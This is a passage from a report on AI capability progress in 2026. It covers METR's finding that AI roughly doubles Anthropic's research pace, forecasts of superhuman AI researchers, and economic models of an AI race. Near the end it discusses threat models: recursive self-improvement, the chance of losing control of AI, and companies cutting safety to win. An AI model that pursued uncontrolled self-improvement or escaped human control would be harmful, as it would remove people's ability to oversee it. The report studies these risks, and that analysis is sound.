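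Grok 4 is a better test. xAI released it in July 2025, when the company's first Colossus site was one of the few places that could handle training on such a scale. The training run used perhaps three times as much compute as Claude Opus 4's, but Transformer reported that Grok 4 was not considered markedly better than Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5. On Whitfill and colleagues' figures, three times the compute should be worth about five months of progress. If the compute estimates are right, xAI must have lost roughly that much through weaker methods. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the company had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, and said that spending more money is easier than developing better algorithms.

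The ranking of models matches developers' total access to computing somewhat better than it matches ownership of the largest site. OpenAI and Anthropic make the two models at the top of the ECI, and each uses two of the five largest sites. Meta has one of the five to itself. Google has none, but it owns a great deal of computing in smaller sites, and Gemini 4 Carbon was close to the leaders. Good models may also lead to more computing, because a company that has one earns more money and can rent more chips.

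### How much can a few cases show?

Of the three large runs considered here, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Mythos Preview, one produced a jump. Even if these were independent trials of the same method, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1 to 91 percent, and the three companies used different methods.

The count is also doubtful. Other companies may have made equally large runs and released ordinary models without outsiders knowing, and GPT-6 could be one of those models. Researchers also sometimes infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, which makes a large run with disappointing results look like a small one and hides cases that would count against scale. This may be why Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is so low.

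Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 suggest that making a training run several times larger probably doesn't reliably produce a jump by itself. The AECI makes it likely that one release can be several months ahead of its company's own trend, even though the intervals are wide and Anthropic chose the tests. A company doesn't need a gigawatt site to get that far ahead. Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, before any of the five largest sites had reached a gigawatt. New Carlisle was the first to do so, in March.

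## Can AI-assisted research cause a jump without a matching rise in compute?

AI-assisted research can raise capability faster than growth in training compute alone would, and it probably already does at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research. So far this looks more like a faster pace of improvement than a single jump. The research also still takes many chips, because researchers have to train models to test most of their ideas.

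### How AI speeds up AI research

Much of the work of improving an AI model is programming. A researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes the code to try it, trains some small models and looks at the results. An AI agent can now do a lot of this, so the researcher can test more ideas. The ideas that work make the next model better, and that model is then more useful for research.

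Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI has changed the company's own work. Its engineers began copying short pieces of code out of chatbots in 2023. Its agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. On the hardest and vaguest programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

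If AI-assisted research went far enough, an AI system could design and train its own successor without human help, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

Faster programming doesn't make an experiment run faster. If a team writes the code in a day instead of two weeks but the training run takes a month, the project takes about 31 days instead of 44. The team can run more experiments at once, but only if it has the chips for them. Some methods may also work only in large models, so small experiments would miss them. New data centers can therefore speed up progress even if no developer uses a whole site for one training run.

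### What METR found

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, and did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

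METR measured progress with Anthropic's AECI and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was about 15.5 points a year, as Anthropic calculated in April, the new rate is about 29.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible reason for this lower figure is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

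METR's scores for unreleased models keep rising faster than the old trend. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's recent system cards, to 1.9. Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single step up with Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that this was a valid reading until METR published the scores for unreleased models.

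METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speedup, perhaps 80 percent, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra progress, AI alone makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. People are still essential, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" there.

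### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

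The AECI scores are public, so outsiders can debate the 1.9 figure. They have much less evidence for assessing the other two important findings. METR credited AI with 80 percent of the speedup and reported no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its reasons for the first finding and its analysis of what might slow progress are redacted. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR considered the right bottlenecks. Even with the full evidence, METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

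METR has some independence from Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

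An earlier disagreement over a much smaller gap shows why access matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

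The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. The company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

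### From faster researchers to faster progress

In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Anthropic inferred that its overall progress was still less than twice as fast. Greenblatt, the Redwood Research analyst, estimated that a true fourfold gain in productivity would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the productivity gain because progress doesn't depend only on researchers' work.

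Greenblatt uses a simple formula for the research itself:

pace of algorithmic progress = (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Economists call the exponent on labor its elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.55, a 1 percent increase in labor speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by about 0.55 percent if the number of chips stays the same. Quadrupling labor therefore makes algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55).

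Better algorithms are also only part of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which don't grow faster just because researchers are more productive. If w is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, a is the elasticity and K is the increase in labor, then:

pace of overall progress = (1 − w) + w × K^a

If w is two-thirds and a is 0.55, a fourfold increase in labor gives 1.76, close to Greenblatt's estimate. The table shows how much the result depends on these two assumptions.

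| Elasticity of labor | Algorithms, with 4 times the labor | Overall, if algorithms are half of progress | Overall, if they are two-thirds | Labor needed to double overall progress, if they are two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 6 times |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times | 4 times |
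| 1 (chips don't matter) | 4.0 times | 2.5 times | 3.0 times | 2.5 times |

Anthropic's figure of "less than 2" holds for any elasticity below about 0.66, or below 0.79 if algorithms account for only half of progress. A fourfold gain produces a doubling only if researchers are considerably more important than chips.

The same formula, applied in reverse to METR's result, implies that if AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, it must be making researchers roughly four to five times as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the true figure could be about ten. She starts from a doubling of the pace of progress, which on her assumptions requires four to nine times the labor. She then adjusts upward because, after months of fast progress, the company has used up the easier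 ideas and needs more labor to keep up the same pace.

Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's figure. Her range is very wide and people are bad at estimating this kind of gain, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. To be twelve times as productive in the formula's sense, a researcher has to do everything twelve times as fast, including thinking, reading and going to meetings.

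Greenblatt made the same point about the original survey in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the gain were really fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI in exchange for technical staff who could work four hours for every hour that passed. He thought AI was very unlikely to be that useful to Anthropic. Before METR's report, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimated that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering produced about a 1.15-fold speedup in AI progress. The formula gives about the same result if algorithms are half of progress.

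### Will a shortage of chips hold research back?

Greenblatt's formula assumes that a company can always make up for a lack of chips with more labor, though at a worsening rate. Chips may instead set a ceiling. If every idea needs an experiment and the company can run only 100 experiments a month, beyond some point more researchers add nothing.

Economists describe the possibilities between these two with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula and 0 if labor and chips are useful only in fixed proportions. With his weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labor could make algorithms improve at most 2.2 times as fast without more chips. With an elasticity of 0.2, the limit would be about 1.2 times.

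METR's results can test these ceilings. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, AI has to make algorithms improve about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. That is well above the ceiling for an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 and about at the ceiling for 0.5. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. Davidson thinks METR's report rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, including some he has seen economists endorse, but not a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always considered more plausible.

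This test works only if Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments did not also start growing faster. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it probably did. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many good ideas, an extra chip for testing those ideas becomes more valuable, so the company should give researchers more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

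In Greenblatt's formula, a company that faces a constant price for chips should increase R&D compute by the same factor as AI increases labor. Labor then accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and chips for 45 percent. Splitting the 80 percent that METR credits to AI in the same proportion gives 44 percent for AI labor and 36 percent for the additional chips.

METR could still be right to credit AI if Tadepalli's argument holds, since better AI would be the reason for buying the chips. But the split affects what would happen if Anthropic couldn't get more chips. On METR's figure, most of the acceleration might continue. On Tadepalli's, almost half of the part that METR credits to AI would disappear, and a limit on chips for research would slow progress even if it didn't affect the largest training runs.

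The weak point is the price of chips. To get more chips for research, a company has to buy them in a tight market or take them away from customers, so each additional chip may cost more than the last. On the same formula, labor would get 80 percent of the credit if the cost of an additional chip rose about two and a half times whenever R&D compute doubled. That seems steep, but chips that serve customers bring in far more money than they cost to rent, so using them for research instead could be expensive.

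Anthropic's public accounts don't settle the matter. The company's spending on R&D compute grew about fourfold a year between 2025 and the first half of 2026. That would support Tadepalli's view only if spending had grown more slowly before AI began to help, and Anthropic has not published the earlier figures needed to check.

The staff METR interviewed describe chips as a constraint. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute." Another said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. This fits METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks in the coming year if Anthropic keeps adding chips. That finding doesn't show how much the company could speed up without more chips.

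Whitfill and colleagues' model for forecasting time horizons rules out an ever-faster cycle of AI improving AI on a fixed number of chips, but only because they assumed that labor can't replace compute. From 2019 to 2025, spending on chips and on researchers both rose steadily, so it is hard to tell from that period which mattered more. Anthropic's past year is more informative, because AI labor grew much faster than a company could expand its workforce by hiring.

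### Reasons to expect a smaller speedup

METR's estimate is about benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a grader can check. AI research includes many such tasks, but also work that nobody can grade quickly, such as choosing which problem to work on. If models improve twice as fast on the first kind of task and no faster on the second, an index made of benchmarks would show a doubling in the rate of progress that users would not notice.

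The comparison period may exaggerate the change. It begins in March 2024, six months before the first reasoning models appeared, so it includes some of the slower progress before them. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower.

Human inventions can also produce an acceleration on this scale. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including some that bend upward, to past data on four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures. Epoch AI linked this to reasoning models, which people had developed before AI could help much. Anthropic could have benefited from another advance like that in the past year. METR doesn't think this explains most of the current speedup, but Anthropic redacted the evidence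 for METR's view.

The survey figures are even more doubtful than the benchmarks. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It concluded that the results were little evidence either way about the risk. METR (2026) had also found in trials that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced software developers, who believed they had worked faster. Newer tools seem to help, but the trials no longer measure the effect reliably.

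Researchers can judge accurately how much AI speeds up single tasks and still overestimate their overall speedup. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The researcher then finishes everything in 55 percent of the time, a 1.8-fold speedup, but may report a figure much closer to ten if they think mainly of the tasks where AI helped.

Counting code can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but the company said this almost certainly overstates their productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much faster Anthropic's research had become, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. A reader pointed out that if programmers used to spend half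 their time on other work, and every piece of code still needed as much of that work, then even instant programming could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI also sped up the other work, or that much of the new code gets less thought and is worth less.

These objections make a doubling less certain, but they don't make a large effect unlikely. METR had evidence beyond surveys and public benchmarks, and its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Even its lowest estimate, 1.1, is an increase.

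### A faster pace or a jump?

If Anthropic's progress continues at 1.9 times the old rate, a model released two months after the last one should gain about 4.9 points on the AECI instead of 2.6. The extra 2.3 points are too small a difference to distinguish from ordinary scatter. After a year, however, Anthropic would be about 14 points above its old trend, equivalent to 11 months of progress at the old rate. AI-assisted research is therefore more likely to produce a lead that builds up over several releases than a large jump in a single model.

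Outsiders could still see a jump if a company used its best models internally for a while before releasing one, even if progress inside the company was smooth. After six months of research at 1.9 times the old pace, the next public model would be more than five months ahead of the old trend.

The faster pace won't necessarily last either. A one-time gain in productivity speeds up research at first, but progress gradually falls back to its earlier rate as ideas get harder to find. The company keeps its lead, but the lead stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of its size. If their estimate of the returns to research computing also applies to research effort as a whole, making every researcher four times as productive would eventually make algorithms about twice as efficient as they would otherwise be. That is equivalent to doubling the training compute, or a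 little over three months of progress. A twelvefold gain in productivity would be equivalent to about six months.

METR's figures imply a larger gain than this. A year at 1.9 times the old pace produces nearly 11 extra months of progress, and METR attributes 80 percent of that, almost nine months, to AI. Even if Anthropic's staff are right that AI makes them twelve times as productive, the model can explain only about two-thirds of those nine months. Either research yields more progress than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, or additional chips and other changes contributed more than METR thought, or the AECI overstates how much the models have improved.

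For the pace to keep increasing, each improvement in AI has to add enough research labor to more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson breaks this into three steps. Better models have to provide more research labor, that labor has to produce more useful research even if the number of chips doesn't grow, and that research has to produce better models. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first step and weaker evidence for the second, where a shortage of chips could still interfere. It changed his view of the third only a little. He concludes that the pace could either keep increasing or not, but he expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if it never sped up further.

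## How soon do forecasters expect much more capable AI, and why do they disagree?

In November 2026, after METR published its study of Anthropic, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for AI that outperforms human experts to within a few years. In the spring, a large panel had given a median date of about 2050. The forecasters define the milestone differently, and they also disagree about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development and whether better scores lead to better work.

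### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing how AI might take over AI research during 2027. On November 10, 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. A SAR is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given only even odds of a SAR before 2029.

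The AI Futures Project's forecasting model starts with effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The August version assumed that the leading AI model had an ECI score of 161 and that each further year of growth in effective compute at the current rate would add 15 points. As AI models become more capable, they do more of the coding and get better at choosing experiments (a skill known as research taste), so effective compute grows faster and the next AI model improves more. The group simulates this loop many times with different assumptions to get a range of dates for each milestone.

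The model also needs an estimate of how capable AI must be to replace programmers. The group calls this milestone the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Its preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding:

months until Automated Coder = T × log₂((U_end − 1) / (U_now − 1))

U_now is the present speedup, U_end is the speedup at the milestone, and T is the number of months it takes the speedup minus one to double. In August, Kokotajlo's best guesses were a present speedup of 2, a speedup of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. With those values, the milestone arrives 21 months later, in May 2028.

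The answer depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. With the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same formula gives mid-2027. With a speedup of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and the original five-month doubling time, it gives spring 2030. The group also extrapolated time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement provides limited reassurance, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views.

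In November, Lifland and colleagues added METR's estimate of research speed to the model and calculated from it that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's August assumptions, the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date for a SAR in those was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because AI's contribution grew less steeply in the remaining simulations.

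They also tried simpler methods. A straight-line projection of recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027, and a projection from staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

The February date is the least convincing of these. It comes from the most extreme futures in a model that had just made a large error, and the group could not firmly establish the cause. The simpler methods provide some support, but several of them also use data from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the speedup or the staff exaggerated their productivity, several of the dates would be too early.

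### The group's record

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI at this level, but their median dates were somewhat later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks how individual forecasts have changed since. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. The table shows their dates for the Automated Coder and those of Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August.

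| Forecaster | Median at the start of 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 80 percent range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The forecast ranges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) are so wide that the medians alone make the forecasts look more precise than they are.

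Some of the changes were based on measurements and others on judgment. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had improved quickly. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At one doubling every four months, the second change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

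The group has also graded its own scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing was mostly on pace, although they guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

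In August, the group judged that AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario's schedule. In November, it calculated that the contribution was five months ahead. Public benchmarks changed much less over those months. The group had mainly changed its view of what was happening inside Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

### What the other forecasts measure

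Other forecasters also expect AI to advance quickly. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He defined superintelligence as AI much better than people at almost everything. Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

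Mowshowitz is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. But if nobody slowed development, he would be surprised if there was still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events. Panelists predicted when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the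 cost of human labor.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Development does not slow | About one in three within a year |
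| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | | About 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | | By 2030 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because a SAR only has to be good at AI research, while the panel's AGI has to be good at nearly every office job and cheap enough to use. The panel also answered six months before METR's study.

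The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance and, if it happened, a 25 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, which together imply only about a 20 percent chance by 2039. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35 percent chance of a more demanding level of ability before 2028, so different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts.

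Recent results favor forecasters who expect much more capable AI sooner. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The panel made a similar error during its own survey. Its median expert and median superforecaster expected the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030, but if the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. Still, underestimating benchmark results for a year or two doesn't show that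 someone is wrong about when AI will be able to do every office job.

### How much does future computing matter?

The AI Futures Project treats new computing mainly as something its forecast depends on. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress at 65 percent of their scenario's pace would take AI from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and the human workforce, the range moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Less construction would therefore delay the milestones, but more construction did not cause the shift in November. Halstead had noted in August that the model's inputs dated from December 2025 and that he now expected more spending on data centers than they assumed.

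The same is true of most of the other short forecasts. Sentinel, Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz all made theirs amid evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and a shortage of chips could hold that process back. Most of the new sites would open too late to cause a jump in 2027, since no site much larger than Colossus 2 is likely before late 2027 or 2028. They have more time to contribute to what Patel forecasts for 2030. The panelists were asked about dates but not about what would cause AGI, so their answers don't show whether they thought new data centers would be decisive.

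Two writers give computing a larger role. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) repeated his argument that more chips for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. New data centers would then contribute to any further acceleration. Davidson raised the possibility that some better algorithms work only in larger models. Developers might then have to increase the size of their training runs to keep finding improvements, no matter how much research AI did. Since August, the AI Futures Project has partly allowed for this by simulating the training run needed to use new algorithms, and its forecasts now show somewhat slower progress in the final stage.

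### Will the 2026 acceleration last?

Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The straight-line forecast of a SAR in July or September 2027 rests on the much weaker assumption that progress continues at its recent pace.

Those dates were eight and ten months away when the group published them. If the acceleration ended at once, so that progress fell from 1.9 times the old pace back to the old pace and gains in research taste slowed by the same factor, the remaining work would take about 15 to 19 months, and a SAR would arrive between February and June 2028. This rough estimate suggests that doubts about the acceleration can explain a delay of less than a year for AI research. They can't explain a difference of decades, unless progress almost stops or AI research turns out to be much easier to automate than other work.

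Forecasters also disagree about the later stages. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil debated the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of this before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. These forecasts are directly comparable because they concern the same event. Neither thought the difference was huge, but Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both think AI's own research would drive the explosion and that new data centers are at most a condition for it.

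### Do benchmark gains carry over to work?

Tadepalli argued that METR's study provides no evidence about the step from a SAR to AI that beats experts in every field. Forecasters who expect later dates often think that AI developers will first have to collect data from those fields, which could take a long time even if AI did all the research on training methods. The study gives them little reason to change their view. Mowshowitz expects instead that a company with a SAR would quickly use it to build AI that can do the work in other fields too.

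The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will speed up AI research as much as forecasters expect. Anthropic has published a chart showing how much of its research and development is automated, and to what degree. The AI Futures Project extended the trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in late 2027. Narayanan thinks people will still have to do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They ship software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited.

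Within AI companies, the gap between tests and ordinary work may be fairly small. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, AI would close the gap on those company tasks in four to six months. That supports forecasts of a SAR more than forecasts of TED-AI, because performance on tasks at AI companies is weak evidence of how well AI would do in a hospital or a law firm.

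Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. He denies that a model like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar jobs, but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

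## Does expecting a jump make developers speed up or slow down?

If much more capable AI may be only a year or two away, each developer has more to gain from building it first, but building it before anyone knows how to control it also becomes more dangerous. In economic models of an AI race, this danger usually slows companies down only if they expect their rivals to slow down too. Several company leaders describe their own situation similarly.

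Countries face similar pressures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if the United States and China both placed enormous value on being first, they would have less time for safety research and find it harder to cooperate on it. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

### Earlier models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016) models the problem as a simple game, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety lowers the company's score, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. A company that cuts safety is more likely to win, which encourages its rivals to cut theirs.

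How much safety a company will cut to win depends on how it would fare if a rival won. A company that would be just as happy to see a rival win has no reason to cut safety, while one that would gain nothing from a rival's success has a strong reason. Expecting a jump probably strengthens the reason to cut safety, because a winner with a far better model would be hard to catch.

The companies in that game choose once and can't react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and decide when to stop for good. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 5 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster. The company keeps going, whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 8 percent, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. A jump would raise both percentages, so its effect depends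 on which one rises more.

When the danger is high enough that both companies want to stop, each still has to find out whether the other has stopped. They always stop by a definite point if they learn this immediately, but they may race until a disaster happens if they learn it slowly. Trust also matters, because a company that thinks its rival will never stop has little reason to stop. When trust is moderate, better information can backfire, because each company may wait for the other to stop first.

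Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models companies that can pause and start again. It assumes that safety research advances at a constant speed and that the danger grows as the best AI model gets further ahead of that research. The companies race when the danger is low and keep roughly to the pace of safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

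Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Developers do have better AI systems than the public can see, as Anthropic did for weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### How Gan's model works

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to put numbers on the effect of competition. Three companies go through a takeoff period, which starts with the Automated Coder and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. An index of capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. It grows according to:

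growth of F = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is a company's total computing capacity, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it uses for capability research. The exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles the pace. φ(F) is AI's own contribution to the research, which rises tenfold over the takeoff.

At full speed, a company uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months. The companies need about 15 months to get halfway up the index and only three for the other half, because better AI speeds up the research.

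Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. At the 5 percent share, S grows by 0.086 a month, or about 1.03 a year. The chance of catastrophe each month, given that none has happened yet, is approximately:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × growth of F] × e^(−S)

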